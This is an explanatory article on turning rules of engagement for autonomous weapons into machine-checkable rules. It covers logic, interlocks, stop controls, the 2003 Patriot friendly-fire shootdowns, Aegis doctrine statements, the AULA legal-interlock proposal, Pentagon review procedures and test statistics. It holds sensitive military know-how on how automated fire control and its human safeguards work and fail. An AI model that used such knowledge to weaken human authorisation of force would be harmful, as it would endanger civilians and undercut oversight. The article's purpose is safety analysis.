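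The group checks an order in stages. Software first confirms that the order uses the vocabulary correctly. It then converts the order into an ontology, a formal description of concepts and the relations between them, and looks for contradictions and missing prerequisites. An analyst can query the result, for instance to check whether any path leads to an attack without a person's permission. Finally, the group runs the mission in a simulator.

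Keeping the missions simple makes such checks manageable. The group's example survey has five goals with three possible outcomes each, so there are at most 243 sequences to examine. A loop could make the number of sequences unlimited. Some later missions needed loops, so Brutzman and colleagues want every loop to have a condition that stops it, such as a deadline, a maximum number of repetitions or low power.

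They worked through four naval missions. Two are rescues, one of a sailor overboard and the other of people in a lifeboat beyond the horizon. In the third, uncrewed craft protect a merchant ship from pirates. The craft find, follow and warn the pirates, but a human commander must confirm the pirates' identity and order lethal force before the craft use it.

In the last mission, an enemy makes a hospital ship appear to emit a warship's radio signals. In one version, uncrewed craft detect the signals and attack at once, which is a war crime. In the other, they compare the signals with other information and need a person's authorisation before using lethal force. No one authorises an attack, so they report the threat and search for whoever is responsible.

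The difference in outcome follows almost entirely from how the two versions were drawn, since only one includes an identification step. The exercise shows that the vocabulary can express the safer order. Nobody tested whether an officer aboard a distant ship, looking at the same false signals, would have refused permission.

By 2020 the group had demonstrated the sailor-overboard mission in interactive simulation, but it acknowledged that it still needed to demonstrate its method on all four missions. Raytheon, a missile manufacturer, paid for the study. The setting also helps, because telling friends, enemies and neutrals apart is much simpler on the ocean than on land, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's project page, *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*.

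### What logic can express and prove

Ordinary logic deals with what is true, but rules about force must also specify what a system ought to do, and in what order. Deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission, adds an operator O for "it is obligatory that". An action *a* is forbidden if it is obligatory not to do it, O(¬a), and permitted if it is not forbidden, ¬O(¬a).

That standard definition of permission is too loose for a weapon because it allows anything that nobody thought to forbid. The base's rule requires explicit authorisation instead. Duties can also conflict, as they do when a drone is above the bus. The standard logic treats an action that is both obligatory and forbidden as a contradiction, so the rules have to rank the two duties. Arkin's prototype resolved such conflicts by checking prohibitions first, and it needed only ordinary logic because it labelled each rule as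 a duty or a prohibition.

Temporal logic adds words such as "always", "until" and "at some earlier time". With □ for "always" and → for "implies", the rule about people near the line of fire becomes

□(PersonNear → ¬Fire)

The base's authorisation contains a mistake about time. If six drones attack and the gun shoots down two, the group is smaller than five, so Group becomes false and the gun stops to request approval for the remaining four just as they get close. The commander meant the permission to last for the whole attack. The team can fix the rule by making Group true if the radar has tracked at least five drones together at any time since the attack began, and by treating the attack as over once the sky has been clear for a minute. The limit of six engagements still applies.

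A proof of consistency would not have found this mistake, because it shows only that the rules don't contradict one another, and firing at five drones but asking about four is not a contradiction. Someone would probably notice the problem the first time they simulated an attack.

Consistency is still worth checking, especially when several people write the rules. The base's rule has eight conditions with three possible values each, so there are at most 6,561 combinations. Software can check them all in moments and list any where two rules conflict or no rule gives an answer. It can also prove that, in a model of the gun's software, the command to fire never occurs while PersonNear is true.

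But that proof is about a value stored in a computer. If the camera misses the cyclist, PersonNear is false and the gun fires, but the proof is still correct. It is also still correct if someone mistypes 150 metres as 15. A gun that never fires satisfies every prohibition, so the team has to check separately that it fires when the commander wants it to.

The choice of programming language can affect how a system treats missing information. The naval researchers used both Prolog, a language for logical rules, and OWL, a standard for ontologies. Prolog normally treats a statement it cannot prove as false, while OWL treats it as unknown. An engineer who moves the base's rule from OWL to Prolog could therefore turn "we don't know whether anyone is there" into "nobody is there" without changing the wording of the order.

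### What encodes well and what does not

Limits on area, time and number are the easiest to encode, because equipment measures them directly and they leave little to interpret. Protected sites are nearly as easy, provided that someone updates the list when, for example, a hospital moves into a school.

Proportionality is harder. Better sensors might estimate how many people a burst of gunfire could injure, but that harm has to be weighed against the military advantage, which depends on facts far from the gun. Saving the fuel store matters a great deal if a brigade needs the fuel tomorrow, and much less if another convoy has just arrived. Arkin's scale represents the military advantage as one number that people choose before the mission, so it can be out of date by the time of the attack.

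Surrender is also difficult, because a robot would have to recognize it. Under Arkin's published procedure, if a target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot does not fire and tells friendly forces to take a prisoner. This rule is easy to write, but it doesn't specify how the robot would recognize either condition, and neither of the scenarios described above involved a surrender. A camera might detect raised arms, but it would also detect them on a man waving to his friends, and it would miss a wounded soldier who can't lift his.

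Hostile intent concerns what someone is about to do. A small drone circling the base at 400 metres may be choosing a target for artillery or photographing a wedding. Speed, direction and altitude give some indication, but an enemy who learns which signs the software uses can avoid them or, like the enemy with the hospital ship, make someone else appear hostile. People also have difficulty judging intent, and a rule strict enough to protect innocent boats may also protect an attacker's. Brutzman and colleagues recall the bombing of the destroyer USS Cole in Yemen in October 2000, when attackers brought explosives alongside in a small boat. They write that the rules of engagement hindered the crew's response.

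Critics conclude that software should not make these judgements. Vestner writes that the substance of international law may require value-based judgement, which people should not delegate to AI. He is less concerned about software that works out which rule applies, since he considers that a fairly simple rational process. But the two tasks are hard to separate, because software that classifies a man as "not surrendering" has already made most of the value judgement in choosing the rules for attacking a combatant.

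In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, disputes the common view that nobody can codify the judgement soldiers use to identify threats. He imagines that intelligence has linked a threat to a white van. Soldiers who see one have to rely on its movements, the time of day, its distance from known threats and whether it behaves unlike local traffic. Santoro argues that if these cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model, and if they are not, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress. To those who say that every battle is different, he answers that a situation too novel for a model trained on extensive data will probably also defeat one tired person with seconds to decide.

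He is right that calling something "judgement" doesn't make it reliable. But a person with enough time may be able to use information the model never received, like the intelligence briefing in the Tomahawk experiment.

Cues are easier for a lawyer to review when they are written as a rule than when they are built into a model. A lawyer can read "no vehicle within 150 metres" and object to it. If a classifier was trained on thousands of examples of suspicious vans, the rule may contain only "threat score above 0.9", and the lawyer cannot tell from that whether the score rises because a van is speeding or because it has stopped outside a mosque. Santoro wants people to settle the balance between missed threats and harm to civilians beforehand, as part of doctrine. The threshold of 0.9 settles it, but only someone who knows how often the classifier is wrong at that score can say what the balance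 is.

### Sending the hard cases to a person

A rule can require the system to hold fire and ask a human whenever a surrender is possible, so the system does not have to decide whether someone is surrendering. In the Postgraduate School's pirate mission, for example, the craft search and give warnings, but the commander decides whether to use lethal force. This approach seems the best answer to the critics, because it is easier to detect that a case might be difficult than to decide it.

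The system still has to detect a possible surrender, and people have to choose how sensitive the trigger should be. Suppose an armed sentry robot meets 1,000 people, ten of whom are trying to surrender. A trigger that responds only to a white flag might catch three of the ten and almost never interrupt the human reviewer. A trigger that responds to raised arms, a dropped object or a person lying down might catch nine, along with 200 people who were doing something else. At 20 seconds a case, reviewing those 209 requests would take about 70 minutes. Catching six more surrenders is well worth the extra hour of work. The tenth person gives no sign that the trigger covers, so he is safe only if the robot lacks authority to fire for some other reason.

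For this reason it is safer to require human approval by default and list the situations in which the system may act alone, as the base's rule does. The rule has no special provision for a drone that trails a white sheet, flies backwards or does something else nobody imagined, but by day the gun will still need human approval to fire on it. During a night attack by six drones it won't, unless the odd behaviour lowers the classifier's confidence. The team could narrow that gap by adding a condition to the authorisation, for example that the drone must be flying towards the base at more than 20 metres a second.

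Some systems, such as an underwater vehicle that is out of contact for days, cannot get a person's permission at the time they need to act. Brutzman and colleagues allow people to authorise some critical steps in advance, with the permission stored on board. A mission can therefore include "human authorisation" even if nobody is available when the vehicle acts. Anyone reading such an order should check both whether a person must give permission and when.

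### Language models as translators

Because large language models can read orders in ordinary English, militaries may be tempted to skip translating them into machine-readable rules. The idea predates today's models. In 2021, Vestner mentioned suggestions that AI might choose which rules of engagement to apply based on its surroundings or mission. He also described US Army laboratory software that let robots understand spoken instructions, carry them out and report back. He added that software managing the rules must not exceed the authority people have given it.

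A language model could help most by drafting rules before deployment. The team could give it the commander's order and ask for conditions, units and defaults, then check the draft as they would any other. If the order forbids firing "while the road is in use" and the model writes "while a vehicle is moving on the road", a test case with a bus broken down on the road will reveal the mistake. A second model could translate the formal rule back into English so the commander can check that it matches his intent. Both models may make the same error of interpretation, so a person has to compare the translation with the original order.

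Letting a language model read the order during an attack and decide whether to fire would remove most of these protections. Nobody would have time to examine its interpretation of "in use". Slightly different wording might produce a different decision, and the team could not check every possible input the way it can with eight conditions.

A language model can do a more modest job while the gun is in service. When the farmer texts the base that he'll be over the east field until three, the model turns his message into an entry in the list of announced flights. Because the list can only prohibit firing, a wrong entry can make the gun hold fire but can't make it shoot. The team could let the model add prohibitions but never authorisations. An attacker might still pretend to be the farmer and announce his own drone, so the base would need to check who sent the message before the entry takes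 effect.

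## Enforcing the rules while the system runs

A rule stored in the gun's computer works only if some part of the system can stop a shot that would break it. If the software that tracks drones and picks targets also checks its own shots, which is the cheapest arrangement, one fault can produce both a wrong shot and the approval for it. For example, if a bad update shifts the software's map by 200 metres, the gun may aim across the road while the software shows the line of fire over the field.

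An interlock is a separate check that blocks an action unless the rules permit it. At the base, it could be a small computer between the targeting software and the firing circuit. The circuit stays open until the interlock closes it, so the gun can't fire if the interlock crashes or loses power.

The interlock also needs its own source of information. If it takes the line of fire from the targeting software, it will repeat any error in the map, whereas a sensor on the gun's mounting can independently measure where the barrel points. The base has only one classifier, however, so the interlock can check only that the classifier reported at least 95% confidence, not whether the drone is an attack drone.

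If a gun stops firing when its interlock breaks, the fuel it guards is left undefended. That is probably the right way for it to fail beside a public road. The captain of a warship far from other traffic, with a missile half a minute away, might prefer a switch that bypasses the interlock. Someone has to choose between these designs before the equipment is wired.

### Limits, log, stop and hand-back

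The interlock also enforces the operating limits, but small details of its design can make them fail. The base allows six engagements a night. If the interlock keeps the count in memory that a restart erases, and it restarts after the fifth engagement, the gun could fire at six more drones. The count has to survive a loss of power. If it is missing, the interlock should treat all six engagements as used.

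A log doesn't prevent shots, but people need one to find out why the gun fired. Each entry should contain the sensor readings, the version of the rules, the result for each condition and the name of anyone who approved the shot. The log should also cover the times the gun held fire. If engineers see that the interlock blocked 50 shots at the farmer's drone in one week, they can fix the classifier before anyone is hurt. The commander has to decide whether the gun may fire when the log isn't working. He might let it keep firing if the log fails during an attack, but refuse to start automatic mode if the log is already broken.

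A stop control can work in two ways. The guard's console can send a stop signal to the gun, or it can send permission every second, so that the gun stops when the permission no longer arrives. If the cable is cut, the guard can't stop a gun that relies on a stop signal, but a gun that needs permission stops automatically. The effect of a stop also depends on the weapon. Bullets can't be recalled once fired, but operators of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system can abort a missile in flight, as John Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

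Hand-back is hard to do well because the person who receives the decision may have had nothing to do for hours. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, quotes a general who described its operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley writes that people who no longer control a system directly are slower to notice problems and to take over.

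The base's gun should therefore warn the guard before it reaches its limit of six engagements, perhaps after the fourth, and show him where the remaining drones are. His approval should apply only to the drone on his screen and expire quickly. If a faulty link delays his answer by 20 seconds, the gun may be pointing at something else by then.

### Doctrine statements on Aegis ships

The US Navy has used rules of this kind since the 1980s in the Aegis system, which defends its ships against aircraft and missiles. According to *Fire Control Systems*, a Navy training text, operators control the radar, the command-and-decision program and the weapons program with "doctrine statements". These set the programs' parameters for the tactical situation and define automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions. In an invented example, a statement could make the system engage any object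 that flies towards the ship below 100 metres, faster than 250 metres a second, and does not identify itself as friendly.

Public documents describe the modes only in outline. The Navy specification *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* requires technical manuals to describe what a ship's combat system can and cannot do in manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation. *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, a training text, lists only an automatic and a manual mode for the gun that serves as a ship's last defense. In Hawley's account of Patriot, semi-automatic mode keeps a human in the loop and automatic mode puts a human on the loop.

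Writing a doctrine statement is separate from putting it into effect. *Weapon Posture 1*, a Navy training slide on the Federation of American Scientists website, describes a state of readiness in which the ship's weapons have their firing devices installed. In this state, the system may be set to track and engage automatically "at command discretion". Even then, according to the slide's notes, operators have to take further steps before any weapon can fire. A crew can therefore prepare its rules in calm conditions, and the commander can decide later whether the situation calls for them.

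Crews need to test a statement before they depend on it. Aegis's training system, one of its nine elements, would be well suited to running simulated targets against a new statement, though the training text does not describe how crews do this. The text describes built-in tests that continuously check for equipment failures and switch to backups. These tests can detect a failed radar but not a badly chosen condition. If a crew's statement also matched a friendly helicopter, the ship could prepare to shoot it down even though every component had passed its test.

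The specification for manuals addresses part of this problem by requiring one volume to give crews information for developing their ship's doctrine, with emphasis on the system's capabilities and limitations. People can't write a safe rule for a radar unless they know which objects it confuses. The public texts explain the mechanism but contain little about its record, so they are better evidence that a navy can run this way for decades than that it does so without mistakes.

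### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot crews also relied on rules that people had written into the system beforehand, and during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two engagements that relied on those rules destroyed friendly aircraft. Early on 23 March, local time, a British Tornado returning from Iraq was descending towards an air base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery fired at the Tornado and killed both crew members.

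The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, found that the battery's crew had followed their rules of engagement, so an interlock that enforced those rules perfectly would have let them fire. The largest fault was in the classification rule. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

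The rule also used the lack of a reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal as one of the features that identified a hostile missile. In the coalition's IFF system, a ground station sends a coded radio signal and a friendly aircraft replies automatically, but a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply. Under the base's rules, by contrast, a missing reading never allows the gun to fire by itself.

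The check that should have blocked the shot failed because it had no working signal. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display, so its crew didn't know to follow the procedure for aircraft without IFF. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The equipment to connect the battery directly to its headquarters was still on its way from the United States, and the inquiry thought this may have made the codes harder to obtain.

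The missing equipment also weakened the human role. The battery's crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and had no broad view of the aircraft around them. They had about one minute to decide, and had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to the inquiry, the Tornado's flight path was changing, so the computer would probably have reclassified it if the crew had waited.

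The Pentagon's news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) attributes the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's transponder, but Ivor Caplin (2004), the minister who presented the British findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. The British account is more useful for writing rules, because transponders fail often enough that a rule has to allow for it. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that the encrypted form of IFF had performed very poorly in the war and that training exercises had already shown the same weakness.

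The board also explained why a rule that rarely fails was still dangerous. Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks. Several batteries could see each aircraft, which created more chances for error. The board called Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success, but judged that its largely automatic operation, designed for heavy missile attacks, was poorly suited to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

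Hawley traces that mismatch to the automatic mode's engagement logic, which came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Once Patriot was in automatic mode, its operators had few ways to influence individual decisions. CNAS stresses that Patriot and Aegis can return quickly to human control when friendly aircraft are nearby. Both accounts can be right, since an operator may be able to switch a mode off quickly and still have no way to correct an individual decision while it is on.

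After the Tornado, commanders tried to add a second check. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then radar interference created a false ballistic missile on the screen. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F-18, and the pilot died.

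Here the radar was wrong, but the false alarm led to a launch because of how the second check was designed. That check held back a decision to fire that the computer had already made, so removing the block was the same as ordering the shot. The human fault was that the officer either didn't know or had forgotten which mode the batteries were in. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile. Hawley thought that unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. At the base, closing the firing circuit must therefore never release a command that was already waiting. The targeting software should have to send a new command, and the interlock should check it from the beginning.

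Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) reports that tests before the war had shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft and missiles. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training and procedures did not cover it. During the war, two of the 11 engagements by US units (18%) were against friendly aircraft. The Army's board concluded that the system was too lethal for crews with such limited training.

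The Defense Science Board recommended that operators have more involvement and control. Hawley also wanted people to make the final decisions, but he doubts that anyone can supervise such a system reliably and thinks it unreasonable to expect them to. In the Tornado's case, narrower criteria and a loaded code might have prevented the shot without asking more of a crew that had one minute. More human control would have helped only if the crew also had better information about what was in the air.

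### Orders as clauses

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a general legal framework that would include the enforcement of orders. The framework, called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), is meant mainly for commercial AI agents that buy, pay and sign on behalf of companies, but a shorter part of the paper applies it to armed forces.

Under AULA, a planner writes a mission order in the usual military format and pairs paragraphs with machine-readable clauses. Each clause sets a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any required notice. An officer approves the whole plan with a cryptographic signature, which ties the clauses to a named person. A "legal interlock" then checks every proposed act before the system carries it out, and either allows it, denies it, escalates it to a person, or forwards it to the remote server that holds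 the system's records.

In a drone or other physical system, a dedicated chip would enforce the most important clauses on board, even when the machine had no contact with its commander. The machine's authority would end outside the area, time and target types set in the plan. An order revoking the mission would stop the hardware only once the order reached it. For some kinds of attack, the plan could require both a commander and a legal officer to approve through separate interlocks.

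Little of this exists for weapons. The paper cites a provisional patent application for the chip, and its worked example is a fictional exercise in which a search-and-rescue drone loses its link while flying through mountains. A paper on weapons is to follow. The open questions include a formal specification, a threat model and empirical testing.

Blycha and colleagues describe the closest evidence, a study in which Kereopa-Yorke and Praino placed a layer of fixed rules between users and four AI models that answered questions for Australian state governments. Across about 12,600 scored answers, the layer improved every model's answers. This supports the idea of keeping rules outside the model, where replacing the model can't change them. But a wrong answer about state policy is easier to correct than a shot at the wrong target, and Kereopa-Yorke and Praino limited their recommendations to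 single answers and excluded systems that act with much autonomy.

AULA's strongest feature for a commander is probably its record. Every result could be traced to a version of the order and to the officer who approved it, even if the enemy later destroyed the machine, as long as the record had already reached the server. AULA's weakest point, which it shares with every interlock, is that a clause does nothing about a matter its writers left out, as Blycha and colleagues accept. They also propose that the interlock reject sensor data that fails a check of its origin, which would stop an enemy from inserting a fake target. But the false missile in the F-18 case would have passed this check, because it came from Patriot's own radar.

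One provision of AULA could be harmful in air defence. If a system sends a person too many requests, AULA narrows what the system may do or requires a second approver, to prevent people from approving by reflex. That is sensible for a company whose software asks to make hundreds of payments. But an attack on the base would also produce a flood of requests, and an enemy could send cheap decoys to trigger the restrictions on the gun.

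Blycha and colleagues argue that several safeguards together make an unlawful act much less likely, as long as they fail independently. Safeguards often share a weakness, as two reviewers do when they look at the same picture. If two safeguards depend on one cable, its failure can disable both. The Patriot battery's delayed communications equipment similarly left the crew without a wide picture and may also have kept them from getting the second IFF code.

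### A night without the link

The base's permission rule has the same weakness. It has no condition about the cable to the guard's console, so if the cable fails, the gun may still fire at large groups of drones with nobody able to stop it. The gun also receives the list of announced flights over that cable, so the list would slowly go out of date.

The team therefore adds a rule that automatic mode continues only if the guard's console has confirmed within the last ten minutes that he is present and the list is current. The table shows one night under the new rule.

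| Time | Event | What the gun does | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01:10 | A reversing lorry cuts the cable just after a confirmation | Stays in automatic mode and sounds a siren | The last confirmation is still valid |
| 01:14 | Six attack drones cross the field, and one turns towards a van on the road | Fires at five and holds fire on the sixth | The five meet every condition, but the van is within 150 metres of the line of fire to the sixth |
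| 01:20 | Ten minutes have passed without a confirmation | Leaves automatic mode | The permission has expired |
| 01:26 | Five more attack drones cross the field | Holds fire and sends requests that nobody receives | A person has to decide, and only the soldier at the gun can |
| 01:40 | Engineers repair the cable | Sends its log, cancels the old requests and stays out of automatic mode | The guard has to check the situation and switch the mode on again |

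From 01:10 to 01:20 no human is in the loop, although the guard is awake and at his console. The commander accepts this because the permission covers so little and because an attacker might cut the cable just before a raid. He also orders the base's own troops to land their drones whenever the siren sounds, since a flight they announce after the cable breaks won't be added to the list.

An enemy who knows the rule can cut the cable and wait 11 minutes. If the permission lasted until four in the morning, waiting would gain him nothing, but the gun might fire for almost three hours with an old list and no one able to stop it. If it lasted one minute, a loose plug could disarm the gun in the middle of an attack. No length removes both dangers, and a second cable on a different route would probably help more than changing the length. So would a well-trained soldier at the gun, who at 01:26 has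 about 20 seconds to judge five drones in the dark.

By contrast, when the crew of the Patriot battery in Kuwait lacked a proper connection, they knew less about the sky around them but kept the same authority to fire in self-defence. A system that loses information should usually lose some of its freedom to act, unless the people who wrote its rules have decided that holding fire is more dangerous.

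### Changing the rules in the field

No set of rules will suit every night, so someone will want to change them while the gun is in service. It seems sensible to make restrictions easier to add than permissions. Any guard could switch off automatic mode or add a prohibition. Only the commander could extend the hours or raise the number of engagements, and he would need the lawyer's agreement to remove a prohibition that protects civilians. Arkin's two-key permission for changes to legal rules served the same purpose.

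Restrictions can also weaken defences. After the F-18 was shot down, according to Hawley, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. There is often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile lands, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. At the base, the commander should have to confirm or lift a guard's restriction within an hour, so that a misunderstanding doesn't leave the gun switched off three nights later.

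Changing the rules is most dangerous during an attack. If a seventh drone is approaching, the commander may want to raise the limit from six to 12, and nobody will have time to consider what else that permits. The team can prepare a few complete sets of rules beforehand, including one for a heavy attack, so that the commander switches between them instead of inventing new ones. Aegis crews prepare doctrine statements in a similar way. The officer in the F-18 case gave his order with the wrong mode in mind, so each console should display the set in force, and a new set should take effect only after everyone who controls the gun has confirmed it.

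The system should not be able to widen its own permissions. Even if the United Nations text no longer bars a weapon from changing its own mission parameters, the base can prevent this by storing the rules in memory that the targeting software can read but not write, and by requiring a physical key to change them. AULA similarly restricts its learning component, which can deny an act or send it to a person but can't approve anything that the clauses forbid.

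A ban on changing parameters can still miss changes in what the parameters mean. Suppose the classifier keeps learning from each night's recordings and starts giving every object a higher confidence score. The threshold is still 95%, and the interlock can confirm that nobody has changed it. But a crop-spraying drone that scored 80% in March may score 96% in June, so the gun is now allowed to fire at drones the commander never meant to include. Blycha and colleagues would treat an unauthorised learning update as a reason to revoke the system's authority. Each evening, the interlock at the base could compare a digital fingerprint of the classifier with the approved one. If they differ, it could block automatic mode until the team has retested the new version.

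Some adjustments have to remain automatic. For example, a radar may raise its detection threshold in heavy rain to avoid reporting gusts as aircraft. A guard can't approve each of these changes, so the team should list the settings that may vary and the permitted range for each. If the threshold needs to go outside its permitted range, the radar should signal that it can no longer detect aircraft well enough, and the gun should leave automatic mode.

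## Testing a system against the criteria before deployment

The team can retest an updated classifier only if it knows which tests the first version passed and what result would have kept it off the base. Before a commander can use a new weapon, lawyers assess whether anyone could use it lawfully, testers measure how often it works, and in some cases senior officials must approve it twice. The gun at the supply base must pass the legal review and the tests, but it may not need approval from senior officials.

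### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The treaty prescribes no procedure, so each state chooses its own reviewers and does not have to publish their conclusions. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its own rules require legal reviews of new weapons. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also requires a review when a military department modifies an autonomous weapon.

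For an ordinary gun, lawyers mainly check that the ammunition causes no forbidden kind of injury and that soldiers can aim at a particular target. The base's gun fires ordinary rounds, so the difficult question is whether its software can tell attack drones from the farmer's drones beside a public road. To answer that, a lawyer needs the error rates and the conditions in which testers measured them, so she can't finish her review before the tests.

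She can also approve the gun with conditions, for instance only in clear weather and over open ground. A review for the whole army can't cover every site, so the base's own lawyer still has to check the road, the field and the local air traffic against those conditions.

### The two senior reviews

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. Any one of the three can stop the weapon by withholding approval. The table shows how the checks change between the two reviews.

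| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations show that the equipment, training and procedures allow it |
| Performance | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed the weapon under those conditions |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Monitoring is in place, and engineers can quickly correct unintended behaviour |
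| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the full review |

The first review also checks that the design and planned use account for risks to anything that isn't a target. The list for the second review has no separate item on these risks, although the legal review and the tests for unintended engagements should cover them.

"Fielding" means putting a weapon into operational use, regardless of how the Pentagon buys it. If a weapon needs the second review, the army can't avoid that review by sending a prototype to defend a real base and calling the deployment an experiment.

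Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior reviews, and neither do devices that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which would probably include a jammer that brings drones down. The directive also exempts supervised weapons that defend occupied bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or uncrewed vehicles. It doesn't cover cyber weapons at all. Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told reporters that other policies govern them, according to DefenseScoop (2023).

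The base's gun qualifies for the exemption only if it selects objects and not people, defends against attacks that are urgent or overwhelming in number, and has an operator who can end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage, even when the weapon fails. The team's rule for a broken cable may not meet the last condition, because the gun can keep firing for up to ten minutes while the guard has no way to stop it. The team could give the soldier posted at the gun a stop switch. Otherwise, the army might have to send the gun for senior review.

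The Pentagon must document why it considers a weapon exempt, but the directive doesn't require it to publish that document or its approvals and refusals. In urgent cases, any of the senior reviewers can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive both reviews. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the waiver as a loophole.

These steps come from the January 2023 directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update that directive and requires an annual review, so the steps may change more often in future.

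### From a criterion to a pass mark

An exempt weapon still needs testing. Verification checks that the system matches its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need. Developmental tests take place while engineers can still change the design easily. In operational tests, soldiers use the system under realistic conditions.

The directive requires all of this but does not define a passing result. It requires unintended engagements to fall to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still performs its function, and it assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The team has to work out what "acceptable" means for its own gun.

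Take the rule that the gun must not fire when a person or vehicle is within 150 metres of the line of fire. Suppose the army plans to install the gun at 100 bases, and at each base someone is that close ten times a year when the gun would otherwise fire. That makes 1,000 occasions a year across all the bases. If the heat camera misses the person on one occasion in 1,000, a gun will fire with someone near the line of fire about once a year. If the army will accept that risk but no more, the failure rate must be no higher than 1 in 1,000.

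The testers then decide what counts as a trial and a failure. A trial might be one attack with one person or vehicle inside the limit, and a failure any shot that the interlock lets through. If the gun's failure rate is *p*, the chance of completing *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, that chance has to fall to 5%:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

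About 3,000 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that a gun's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The 95% means that a gun with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass this test at most one time in 20.

At 20 trials a night, the test takes 150 nights. If the testers decide beforehand to allow one failure, they need about 4,750 trials. The test can also reject good equipment. A gun that fails once in 2,000 trials is twice as reliable as the army requires, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure.

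The trials also have to be independent. If testers stage 30 scenes and repeat each 100 times, the software may react almost identically to every repeat. The evidence could then amount to little more than 30 trials, which would show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10. A simulator can produce thousands of different scenes overnight, but it tests the camera's software on simulated heat, and a real cyclist in a wet coat may look different.

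The team also needs a pass mark for usefulness, such as the gun shooting down nine out of ten attack drones that the rules allow it to engage.

### Why a 99% accurate recogniser can be wrong half the time

The same software can look excellent or poor depending on the share of hostile drones in the test. Suppose a radar tracks 10,000 objects, of which 100 are hostile, and the software catches 99% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,900 harmless ones. It raises 99 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so only half of its alarms are correct.

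A supplier can truthfully claim 99% accuracy for a system whose alarms would mostly be false in use. In a test with equal numbers of hostile and harmless drones, 99 out of 100 alarms would be correct. At a quiet base where only one object in 1,000 is hostile, about one alarm in 11 would be correct. The Patriot missile system had a similar problem in 2003, when its radars detected thousands of friendly aircraft for every Iraqi missile.

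If one object in 100 is hostile, 99 out of 100 alarms will be correct only if the recogniser flags no more than about one harmless object in 10,000. By the earlier calculation, testers need to run about 30,000 independent harmless tracks without a false alarm to demonstrate that rate.

The base's rules reduce the danger because the gun fires by itself only at groups of at least five, and harmless drones rarely fly in such groups. But a nearby village might put on a drone display. If the classifier mistakes one drone in the display for an attacker, it may well make the same mistake about the rest, so the group condition would not protect them. Testers should therefore include groups of harmless drones in the tests, even if the guards have never seen such a group.

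### Trained behaviour

A lawyer can read the interlock's rules, and software can check every combination of their eight conditions, but neither is possible with the classifier. Training on labelled pictures adjusts a very large number of internal values until the classifier labels most of the pictures correctly, and no line of code defines what an attack drone looks like. Testers also can't try every picture, since even a grid of 20 by 20 black or white dots has more possible patterns than there are atoms in the observable universe. They have to test a sample and assume that the pictures the gun takes later will resemble it.

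That assumption often fails when the setting changes. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that performance can drop quickly outside training conditions, sometimes because of differences a person would consider irrelevant. In one of their examples, engineers train a weapon on many landscapes but test it only in temperate parts of Europe. As they tune it to do well there, it may get worse in tropical terrain, even though it was trained on such terrain. The paper argues for regulation and doesn't test a weapon, but civilian AI is known to fail this way.

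The base's classifier might pass every test in June but not be used in snow until December. The team should list the conditions in which it passed and treat any others as unknown. Under the permission rule, the gun would then need the guard's permission to fire in those unknown conditions.

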